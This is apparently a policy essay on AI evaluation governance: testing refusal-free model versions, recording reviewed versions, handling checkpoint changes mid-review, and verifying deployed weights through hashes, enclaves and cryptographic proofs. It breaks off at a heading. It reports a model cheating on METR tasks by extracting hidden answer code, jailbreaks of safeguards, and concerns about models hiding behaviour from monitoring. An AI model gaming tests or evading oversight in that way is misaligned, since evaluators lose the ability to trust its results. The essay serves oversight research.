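A reviewer who tests only the released system learns what ordinary users will get, but not what the model could do if its safeguards failed. UK AISI's jailbreaks suggest that safeguards are likely to fail, at least against determined attackers.

Refusals can also hide a dangerous ability. On one of OpenAI's tests, which asks 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.4 scored 65%, or 83.8% if refusals counted as correct answers. OpenAI's warning level is 80%, so whether the model reached it depended on how one counted the refusals. Counting them all as correct probably overstates the ability, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong. Testing a version that does not refuse measures the ability directly.

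SecureBio had such a version when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It received two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version, and OpenAI turned off its biological filters for the assessment. OpenAI's card does not define "railfree"; since the filters were already off, the term presumably means that OpenAI had removed or weakened the model's own refusal training. Refusals had limited SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol got the highest score yet on a test of getting DNA orders past screening.

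For several of SecureBio's tests, OpenAI's card reports the strongest result from any version but does not identify that version. Readers can use this to estimate the upper limit, but they cannot tell how the released model would score.

Testing a version of the model with reduced safeguards cannot replace testing the released version, because it does not measure how often users would be refused or how hard the filters are to get past. The two versions should match in everything except their safeguards. If reviewers run the reduced version at higher effort or with better tools, they cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from the safeguards. Removing refusals by further training also changes the weights, so the record should identify both sets of weights.

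Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use the reduced version to help with a cyberattack, and that what testers learn about getting around filters would help attackers if it leaked. They suggest giving access through the developer's own interface, so that testers never hold the weights.

### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation comes close to this arrangement. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a railfree version, and the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users do not see. It also supplied updated answers to a METR risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software.

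METR wanted to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
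|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI rather than its own measurement. Access to the right versions did not help much because the problem was with the tests.

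METR also could not rule out future models learning to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. It thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Even for this evaluation, METR does not say in its post whether the estimates came from the final checkpoint or the railfree version, or which effort setting it used. METR suspects that the prompts in its testing software and the wording of its tasks also affect the rate of cheating, so the record of a test should include them.

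METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. A government reviewer would need the right to publish at least which version it tested and what it found.

### When a finding names only the product

In September 2026, many people compared Astra's 99.9% on the ARC Prize games with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two scores came from different software, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The model had improved a lot, but the public comparison mixed that improvement with the effect of different software. ARC Prize had labelled the conditions,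 but many people left the labels out when they repeated the numbers.

Sometimes even a careful reader cannot tell under what conditions a model was tested. UK AISI's post reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Chance could easily explain a difference of one success. But the card also warns that its comparisons use recent snapshots of older models, whose scores may differ slightly from those published before. With only the name "GPT-5.5", outside readers cannot rule out that the two results came from different snapshots.

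A product name can also cover two models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to Claude Opus 5 instead. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a tester who asks mostly about hacking would probably trigger them far more often, and could end up reporting Opus 5's results as Fable 5's.

### A sample record

The record below is for an invented model, Larch 2. If the developer changes a fixed part, the finding no longer applies unless there is further evidence. If the developer changes a part within the stated limits, the finding still holds. The developer can change a free part without telling the reviewers.

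| Part | What the reviewers examined | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint L2-0914, with a hash to identify the file | Fixed | None |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit on all public servers | Changeable within limits | 16-bit allowed if the reviewers tested it too; nothing below 8-bit |
| System instructions | Version 7 in the app; none for customers who connect their own software | Changeable within limits | The developer may edit the style section, but not the four safety paragraphs |
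| Reasoning effort | Low, medium and high | Changeable within limits | Any of the three may be the default; no new setting |
| Safety filters | Biology filter 3.2 and hacking filter 5.0, with their blocking thresholds | Changeable within limits | The developer may block more, but not less |
| Tools and software | Web search, a code sandbox without internet access, and agent software 2.4 | Changeable within limits | Repairs allowed; no new tools or permissions, and no change to how the software stores reasoning |
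| Who may use it | The public; 40 vetted security firms with hacking filter 5.0-V | Changeable within limits | Up to 60 firms that pass the same checks; no other group gets the looser filter |
| Menus, colours and prices | Not examined | Free | None |
| Reduced version, for testers only | L2-0914-R, trained from L2-0914 to stop refusing, with filters off and other settings unchanged | Fixed | The developer may not release it |

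The limits are narrow because a small change, even a repair to the agent software, can have a large effect. In the ARC Prize results, changing how software stored reasoning nearly tripled a score. The limits should also be clear enough that the developer and the reviewers can agree on whether a change is within them. For example, a list of paragraphs in the instructions that must stay the same is clearer than a rule allowing "minor wording changes."

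Some of this detail, particularly the blocking thresholds, would help attackers. For this reason, OpenAI keeps its full internal report on its safeguards private, and its card is a public summary of that report. Reviewers could likewise hold the full record and publish only the version labels, the status of each part and the date.

### If the developer cannot freeze everything

Developers can object that no record will stay accurate for long. OpenAI says in its card that it is "continually iterating" on its models, and many of the changes improve safety. UK AISI reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after each round. A rule that froze the filters on the first day would have left the known weaknesses in place until release. The system instructions also contain OpenAI's rules for when the model must ask a user for confirmation, partly so that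 OpenAI can update them quickly.

The objection is sound for filters and instructions, so the sample record lets the developer change them within limits. It is weaker for the weights, because a developer can keep training a new checkpoint while reviewers test the old one. The record only prevents the developer from presenting the new checkpoint as the one the reviewers examined.

A dated record is useful even when many parts change. If the developer logs every later change against it, a reader can see that a jailbreak test used hacking filter 5.0 and that users now get 5.1. The test still shows what the older filter could withstand, and reviewers know which test to repeat first.

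The record also lets other people repeat a test, if the reviewed version still exists. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders keep access to a model after updates replace it, so they can replicate earlier results. Storing a checkpoint costs little compared with training it, but running a large model for a few testers ties up expensive chips. A developer could reasonably agree to keep the reviewed version available for a fixed period, say six months, and to store the files for longer.

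## What to do when the model changes during the review

A record of the reviewed version lets reviewers see when the developer has changed something. They then have to decide how much of their earlier work still applies and whether the deadline should move.

### Five possible responses

Suppose the reviewers have 30 days, and on day 18 the developer sends a new checkpoint that it now plans to release. The reviewers can refuse it and finish examining the old one, or switch to it and keep the deadline. They can also ask for bridging evidence that lets them rely on their earlier results, extend the review (here by ten days), or restart it.

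| Response | Answer due | Days on the new checkpoint | What the finding describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the new checkpoint | Day 30 | 0 | The old checkpoint |
| Switch and go on | Day 30 | 12 | The new one, after a shorter review |
| Ask for bridging evidence | Day 30, if the evidence holds | Up to 12 | The new one, partly through results from the old one |
| Extend by ten days | Day 40 | 22 | The new one |
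| Restart | Day 48 | 30 | The new one |

Reviewers can do more in 12 days on the new checkpoint than in the first 12 days of an ordinary review, because they already have working access and tests they can rerun.

Developers will plan around whichever rule the reviewers adopt. If reviewers always refuse new checkpoints, a cautious developer will finish training before it submits a model, but a hurried one will submit early, release the reviewed version and replace it a week later. If a developer fixes a fault during the review, it will have to release either the reviewed version, which still has the fault, or a fixed version that no outsider has tested.

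If reviewers always switch to the new model and keep the original deadline, the developer can submit a half-finished model to start the clock and send the real one on day 28 of a 30-day review, leaving reviewers two days to examine it.

With a fixed ten-day extension, reviewers would have 12 days for a checkpoint that arrived on day 28. If the developer can get only one extension, as with major amendments to drug applications, it will tend to save up its changes and send them together, which makes it harder for reviewers to work out which change caused a new problem. It would be better to guarantee reviewers a minimum time with the last version. For example, their answer could be due on day 30 or 20 days after the last change, whichever is later. A checkpoint that arrived on day 5 would cause no delay, one on day 18 would move the answer to day 38, and one on day 28 would move it to day 48.

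Restarting the clock gives reviewers the most time, but it also gives the developer the strongest reason to avoid changes, including safety fixes. It also encourages the developer to describe a new version as the old one with small adjustments.

Bridging evidence requires more work from the developer rather than more time, at least when the two versions are similar. The developer therefore has reason to keep the old checkpoint and to make changes it can explain. However, if the developer also chooses and runs the tests, it can pick ones that are unlikely to find a difference.

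### The Boeing 737 MAX

A change made during an aircraft's safety review contributed to two crashes. In June 2012 Boeing applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of its 737 airliner. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward and higher up than on earlier 737s. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could push it up further, and in one mandatory test manoeuvre the pilots' controls did not resist as smoothly as the rules require.

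Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. At first, MCAS activated only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely encounter, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In March 2016, test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the previous limit. Managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the plane, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

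Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake, and the higher limit made that assumption much more important. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved a little over one degree in four seconds. The original limit would have stopped a single activation after about two seconds, whatever the pilot did, but under the new limit it could continue for about nine seconds.

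The evidence that pilots would respond within four seconds was weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA guidance behind this assumption. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no specific FAA rule required it to.

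#### What the FAA knew

Boeing expanded MCAS before it submitted its formal safety assessments, although people often say the expansion came afterward. They reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, eight and ten months after the redesign, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) describes. FAA managers said it was not unusual for manufacturers to submit them so late. However, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function.

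By then the FAA had little time to examine them. In December 2016 it accepted the first assessment and left its approval to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, but it also left approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the plane two months later.

Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded system in test flights. This is consistent with AIN's account, in which flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. On the day managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots'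 manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound minor. In 2013, employees worried that emphasising it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the plane's trim. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and called it new. The 2013 plan shows how extra scrutiny can discourage an applicant from drawing attention to something new, but it came before the redesign, so it does not prove that anyone concealed the later change.

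#### The crashes and the lessons

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. In all, 346 people on the two planes died.

The late change was only part of the cause. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it. Boeing's earlier version, for a military tanker, used at least two sensors, activated only once at a time and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though nobody can test that.

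After the first crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no breach of the rules. The procedure had allowed a major change without a new review of the whole system. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS assessments until after that crash.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that applicants describe, as early as possible, any change in what a system does, even if they think the change is low-risk. It also recommended that the FAA reject descriptions scattered over several documents. Both recommendations would suit AI reviews, because a developer could easily tell the testers about a new checkpoint while the officials who write the finding still rely on results from the old one.

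### How drug regulators compare versions

The FDA expects bridging evidence if a company changes a drug between the main trials and the launch. For an ordinary pill, this can be a bioequivalence study. A few dozen healthy volunteers typically take both versions at different times, and researchers measure the total amount of the drug that reaches the blood and its peak level there.

The FDA generally accepts the versions as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them lies entirely between 80% and 125% on both measures. These limits are symmetrical for ratios because 80% (4/5) is the reciprocal of 125% (5/4).

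Suppose the new pill delivers 95% as much of the drug as the old one. If the interval runs from 88% to 103%, the pill passes. If the company tested only a few people and the interval runs from 78% to 116%, the pill fails, even though the difference between the pills is not statistically significant. Testing too few people therefore makes a company's pill less likely to pass.

Biological products, such as antibodies, are harder to compare because living cells make them, and a change in the process can alter the molecules in many small ways. An international guideline from 2004, ICH Q5E, sets out how to show comparability after a manufacturing change. The company starts with laboratory tests and goes on to animal or human studies if doubts remain. The products made before and after the change must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the company must know enough to conclude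 that any remaining differences will not make the product less safe or effective.

Companies sometimes fail this comparison. When Genentech took over production of efalizumab, a psoriasis antibody, from its partner Xoma, Genentech's material did not meet the preset standard in a study of blood levels. The companies ran another large trial before applying for approval.

Reviewers of AI models could copy the order of the tests, running cheap ones first and expensive ones only if doubts remain. They cannot copy a simple standard such as the 80% to 125% range for blood levels, because nobody has found a measurement that predicts a model's behaviour as well as blood levels predict the effect of a pill. Two checkpoints that write equally good code may differ in how readily they help with a biological weapon. Reviewers therefore need a separate comparison for each serious risk, and they should choose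 the tests before they see any results.

### Testing whether two checkpoints differ

UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack. The first finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge whether chance could explain such a gap. Given nine successes in 20 attempts, it gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the checkpoints were equally good. A split of 3 and 6, in either direction, has a 30% chance, and more uneven splits add another 7%. The p-value is therefore about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

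This does not show that the checkpoints were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better, so the data fit both no improvement and a very large one. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per checkpoint would produce a significant result only about one time in eight.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, reviewers would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint by the usual formula, or about 49 with the more cautious Fisher's test. With three attempts each, they could never detect it, because the p-value would be 0.10 even if the old checkpoint failed every time and the new one always succeeded. A developer that only had to report "no significant difference" could guarantee that result by running very few tests.

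Reviewers can learn more from each attempt by counting the steps a model completes instead of recording only whether it finishes. They also need tasks that neither checkpoint always passes or always fails. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises every time, so a much stronger checkpoint would have got the same score. AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), partly to keep scores low enough to measure. Both checkpoints should have the same limit for a fair comparison, because recent models do much better with more tokens.

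### Showing that two checkpoints are close enough

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The reviewers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then assume that the checkpoints differ by more than this margin, and accept them as equivalent only if the data rule that out. The bioequivalence rule works this way.

A safety reviewer mostly needs to know whether the new checkpoint is more dangerous, so a one-sided version is enough. The table gives the approximate number of attempts needed for an 80% chance of the right answer. The first row allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and the other rows allow a 5% chance of accepting a checkpoint that is worse by the full margin.

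| What the reviewers want to establish | True rates assumed | Attempts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoints differ | 30% and 60% | 42 |
| The new one succeeds at most 20 points more often | 30% for both | 65 |
| The new one succeeds at most 10 points more often | 30% for both | 260 |
| The new one complies with harmful requests at most 1 point more often | 2% for both | 2,400 |

The last row needs the most attempts but is probably the cheapest, because software can send thousands of short requests and grade the answers. The calculation assumes the requests are independent, so 2,400 near-copies of one request would not be enough. The simulated attacks are much more expensive. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 260 attempts could use 26 billion tokens for one checkpoint on one test. Reviewers can save half of that if they have already run enough attempts on the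 old checkpoint.

If a developer had to show equivalence on 20 independent tests, and two identical checkpoints had an 80% chance of passing each one, they would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Reviewers should therefore require equivalence on a handful of tests for the most serious risks and use the rest to look for unexpected changes.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that statistics cannot provide. Ten extra points on a task that takes a skilled attacker a few minutes may not matter, but ten extra points on taking over a whole company network probably would.

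### A rule that depends on the kind of change

No single response suits every change, so reviewers could decide in advance how to treat each kind. A stricter filter does not justify restarting the review, but reviewers cannot rely on old results for a new base model. The last column of the table shows when the answer would be due if the change came on day 18 of a 30-day review.

| Change | Reviewers' response | Answer due |
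|---|---|---|
| A stricter filter, or a fix for a fault the reviewers reported, without retraining | Go on, and repeat the tests of the safeguards | Day 30 |
| A looser filter, a new tool or wider access | Spend at least ten days testing the system with the change | Day 30 |
| Further training meant to affect only refusals or tone | Ask for bridging evidence within three days; if it fails, spend at least 20 days on the new checkpoint | Day 30 or 38 |
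| Further training meant to improve the model's abilities | Spend at least 20 days on the new checkpoint | Day 38 |
| A new base model | Restart | Day 48 |
| Any change the developer did not report | Restart on the day the reviewers discover it | Day 48 or later |

The figures of 20 and ten days are rough guesses that a regulator should revise with experience. The reviewers would choose which row of the table applies after the developer describes the change and supplies both checkpoints. They would also decide which bridging tests to use and run some themselves. A developer could avoid most delays by making its changes in the first ten days, which would also help the reviewers. The last row is harsh so that a developer gains nothing by staying silent about a change, though a government running a voluntary scheme could enforce it only if the developer had agreed to wait.

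The best objection to this rule is that it sorts changes by what the developer did, but the danger depends on how the change affects the model's behaviour. Boeing changed MCAS to improve handling near a stall, and the change also gave the software much more power over the plane. AI training can have even less predictable side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A developer could accidentally cause a similar change while honestly describing its training as narrow.

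Someone who accepts this objection would give every change to the weights the same 20 days. That rule is simpler, and a developer could not gain time by calling a change minor. But it would delay the release whenever a developer retrained the model to fix a refusal problem after day 10, so some developers would leave such problems unfixed until after the release.

Reviewers can reduce the risk by running a short, varied set of tests on every new checkpoint, whatever the developer says about it, and moving the change to a stricter row if anything unexpected appears. This would probably catch a broad change like the one Betley and colleagues found, because reviewers can easily ask thousands of short questions. The tests are much less reliable for long tasks such as simulated attacks, where reviewers who ran ten attempts would miss a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% about seven times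 out of eight.

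## Checking that the released system is the reviewed one

Even when the reviewers' finding describes the exact checkpoint that the developer plans to release, an engineer could load an older file onto the servers by mistake, or the company could switch to a cheaper version after the review. Regulators of slot machines, voting machines and nuclear reactors have the same problem, so they check the delivered product against the approved one.

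### Slot machines

A slot machine's software decides whether a player wins, so a casino or a manufacturer could profit from changing it after approval. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* defines the "control program" as any code that affects the result of a bet, including the code that generates random numbers, turns them into wins or losses, and pays the winner.

Regulators check this software with a hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. According to the Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*, the commission hashes a program when it approves it. Regulators can then hash the copy a casino receives and compare the two. In Nevada, operators can do the check themselves. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Nevada Gaming Device Approval Status Database* (2008) introduced a tool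 that hashes a program and looks up whether the state has approved it. Inspectors can also hash the software of machines already on the casino floor, but the test laboratory GLI (2023) warns that this is slow when there are many machines.

The machine can also check itself. Under South Dakota's *S.D. Admin. R. 20:18:17:02*, a slot machine that finds a file it cannot authenticate must immediately enter a "tilt condition" and log the error with the time and date. It stays in that condition until staff have fixed the error and every file passes. Nevada (2020) can discipline anyone who operates an unapproved machine or one with a significant unapproved modification.

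Washington computes its hashes with two old methods, MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have shown that, with either method, someone can construct two different files with the same hash. A cheating manufacturer would have to prepare both files before approval, because it is far harder to construct a file that matches the hash of an existing program. An AI developer also controls its files before the review and could do the same, so reviewers should use a newer method such as SHA-256.

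### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems. Certification is voluntary for manufacturers, according to the EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual*, although some states require it.

Programmers write source code, which a computer has to translate into a program that can run. A manufacturer could show the laboratory clean source code and ship a program made from something else. The EAC's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* describes how the laboratory prevents this by making the program itself. After reviewing the source code, and confirming by hash that nobody has altered outside components such as the operating system, it takes three steps:

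1. It completely erases a computer by a government-approved method. The manufacturer may watch.
2. It loads the source code, checks by hash that this is the code it reviewed, makes the program, and hashes the result.
3. It installs the program on the voting hardware and hashes every file.

According to this account, the laboratory then tests the resulting system. An archived EAC page gives a different order, in which the laboratory makes the trusted build after the EAC approves the test report. In that case the hashes identify a program that nobody has tested, and the test results apply to it only if rebuilding changed nothing. Reviewers of AI models can avoid this problem by hashing the weights on the machines where they run their tests.

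The states then receive the hashes, according to *Mastering Hash Validation*, a training presentation from the Texas Secretary of State. Cochise County, Arizona's *High Level Election Equipment Certification Process* (2025) describes the last step there, in which election staff compute their own hashes after installation and after any upgrade, and compare them with the laboratory's.

The federal scheme is voluntary, so the response to a mismatch depends largely on the state and county. The obvious response is to take the machine out of use, find out what changed, and reinstall the certified software. The cause may be innocent, such as a missed update.

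Some voting machines have the check built in, as VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* describes for one manufacturer's products. A self-check catches accidental changes, but altered software could display the hash that officials expect. The evidence is stronger if a separate component, which the software cannot control, measures the files and signs the result.

### The foundation at Vogtle

Inspectors cannot hash a reactor, because no two buildings are identical. The NRC instead writes a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC, into the combined licence. Docketing only starts the review, while the ITAAC decide whether the company may use what it has built:

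1. The company carries out each inspection, test or analysis and sends the NRC a notice explaining how the result meets the criterion. NRC inspectors examine a selection.
2. If the company later learns of something that undermines a completed item, it has to tell the NRC.
3. Months before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC publishes a notice, and people the plant may affect can ask for a hearing on whether it meets the criteria.
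4. The NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria. Only then may the company load fuel.

The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012. Their operator, Southern Nuclear, completed the list for the first, Unit 3, in the summer of 2022 and loaded its fuel that October.

In 2012, the first year of construction, NRC inspectors found that steel reinforcing bars in the foundation slab of Unit 3 did not follow the approved design. Southern Nuclear could change the steel or ask the NRC to change the design, and it asked for a licence amendment. According to the NRC's notice, the amendment would revise the structural code for anchoring certain bars in the concrete.

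In January, Southern Nuclear also sent a preliminary request, *Basemat Shear Reinforcement Design Details* (2013). Such a request asks whether the NRC objects to construction continuing while it considers an amendment. The company accepts the risk of having to undo the work if the NRC refuses the amendment. The NRC granted it, and Southern Nuclear poured the slab in March 2013.

The inspectors found the problem while the steel was still visible. Once the concrete was poured, the company would have had to break it up to fix the problem. AI reviewers should likewise compare the versions before release, especially when the developer plans to publish the weights.

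The parties resolved the mismatch by changing the approved design. This is acceptable if the regulator examines the change as carefully as it did the original design, but it puts pressure on the regulator to approve what the company has already built. The acceptance criteria can also change. The NRC's *Consistency and Clarification Changes to Annex Building, Auxiliary Building, and Basemat ITAAC* (2018) records amendments to both Vogtle licences and an exemption from part of the certified design.

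The NRC sorts design information by how much approval a change needs. A company needs an exemption to depart from the most basic information, Tier 1. It needs the NRC's prior approval to change the next group, Tier 2*, which included the anchoring of the bars. It can change much of the rest on its own, within set limits. The sample record for the invented model Larch 2 divides the parts of an AI system similarly.

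### Version labels, hashes and signatures

The simplest evidence about a hosted AI model is the developer's own label. With some answers, OpenAI returns a field called system_fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of this field for six model names over two months. They found no name with a sufficiently stable fingerprint, even among the dated versions that developers offer to customers who want a model that stays the same. A new fingerprint may reflect different servers or software rather than new weights, so an outsider cannot use it to tell whether a finding still applies.

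A hash ties the finding to a file. *Model signing*, an open-source project, adds evidence of who vouched for the file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that works with models of any format and size. It hashes the model's files, which can number in the hundreds, and signs the hashes with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key. If any file differs, the check fails. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the person checking also specifies whose signature they expect, so a valid signature from anyone else fails too.

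Signing addresses the risk that somebody tampers with a model as it passes from the team that trains it to the team that runs it. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the project, points out that these are often different teams. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper, presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about a model.

For a closed model, signing leaves most of the problem unsolved. Users cannot download the weights to hash them, and the developer could sign the reviewed file but run another one. Reviewers can address this only by inspecting the servers on site, as gambling inspectors do on the casino floor, or by having the hardware report what it has loaded.

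A matching hash for the weights file also doesn't cover anything outside it. The developer would have to hash the system instructions, filters and supporting software separately, which takes almost no effort. A mismatch shows only that something differs, because saving the same weights at lower precision changes the hash completely, and so does altering a single number. Reviewers therefore need a hash for every version of the file that the developer will run.

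### Attestation by the hardware

The operator of an ordinary server can read and change everything on it. Some chips can set aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypt its memory so that the operator cannot interfere with it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract, producing a signed report called an attestation.

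In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to connect a safety test to the service that users reach. The developer uploads its encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and code, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the tests and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the score.

When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave fetches that attestation and hashes the weights the developer loads. If the hash doesn't match the attestation, the enclave shuts down and the service stops automatically, much as under South Dakota's rule for slot machines. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

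The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Because memory was limited, the researchers had to store the weights at 4-bit precision. The model answered 51.4% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly and produced about two tokens a second, compared with 58.9% and 202 tokens a second for a 16-bit version on a graphics chip.

Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but that ratio matches their price for the same kind of processor without an enclave. Their prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics chip, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. They expect a version on graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. They note that the enclaves they considered could not yet span several such chips, which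 a frontier model would need.

Their design lets a developer test a compressed copy and then offer the full model. The enclave attests only that it made the copy from the original, and users are supposed to accept the copy's test results as a good approximation. But the small Qwen model complied with more deceptive requests at 4 bits than at 16, so the developer would still need bridging evidence that the copy's results apply to the full model.

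Attestation also requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several enclave designs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers. This would make the results more trustworthy but the weights less safe, because breaking any one enclave would expose them. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties the developer to particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

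Attestation can cover instructions and filters if the developer runs them inside the enclave. A filter on a separate server needs its own.

### Proofs that a given model wrote an answer

Cryptography can be used to check a computation without trusting the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, in this case the weights.

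In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) turn the model's calculation into a long list of equations. The developer runs the model on a set of test questions and produces a proof for each result. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so anyone can confirm that the same weights produced all the results.

After release, a user or auditor can pick an answer that the service gave and challenge the developer to prove that the same weights could have produced it. If the developer cannot produce a proof with the matching hash, it fails the challenge. South and colleagues leave it to others to set the penalty.

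Because each challenge covers only one answer, auditors should choose answers at random. If the developer used the wrong model for 10% of answers, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance of catching it. If it used the wrong model for 1%, auditors would need about 300 challenges for a 95% chance. The developer must also be unable to predict which answers the auditors will choose.

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation the proofs require. In 2024, South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to prove a single calculation, which produces one token, by a language model with 250,000 parameters. They said these limits ruled out proofs for frontier models for the time being.

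Later systems are far faster, though published estimates can be misleading. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, and an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate pass for each token. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's time per parameter and per token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. Proving a finished answer of that length would then take about 13 minutes.

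*Sable* took between 0.48 and 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token. Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip. *Sable* does not hide the weights, so a developer could not yet use it for a closed model. Song reports that FlashProve, the most efficient system known to him that hides the weights, takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the text. A developer that used it to prove one answer in a thousand would add less than a tenth to its computation for reading.

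Other researchers save time by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers of the model and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) records the whole calculation of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals small parts of it, while zkLLM took 388 seconds for the same model. The faster method's guarantee depends on standard cryptography and also on an assumption about how well the internal values of different models can be told apart.

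Song's own system also checks a random sample. Its proofs cover the weights, numerical precision, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token. With the default settings, a developer could get just under half of the computation in a category wrong and still pass. Lowering this tolerance to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computing. The first version doesn't cover separate safety filters, so a developer could switch them off without affecting the proof. Song, who works independently, has released the code, but the largest model for which he reports a full-sized proof has only 0.6 billion parameters. That proof took 450 seconds to make and a hundredth of a second to check.

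### Comparing answers from outside

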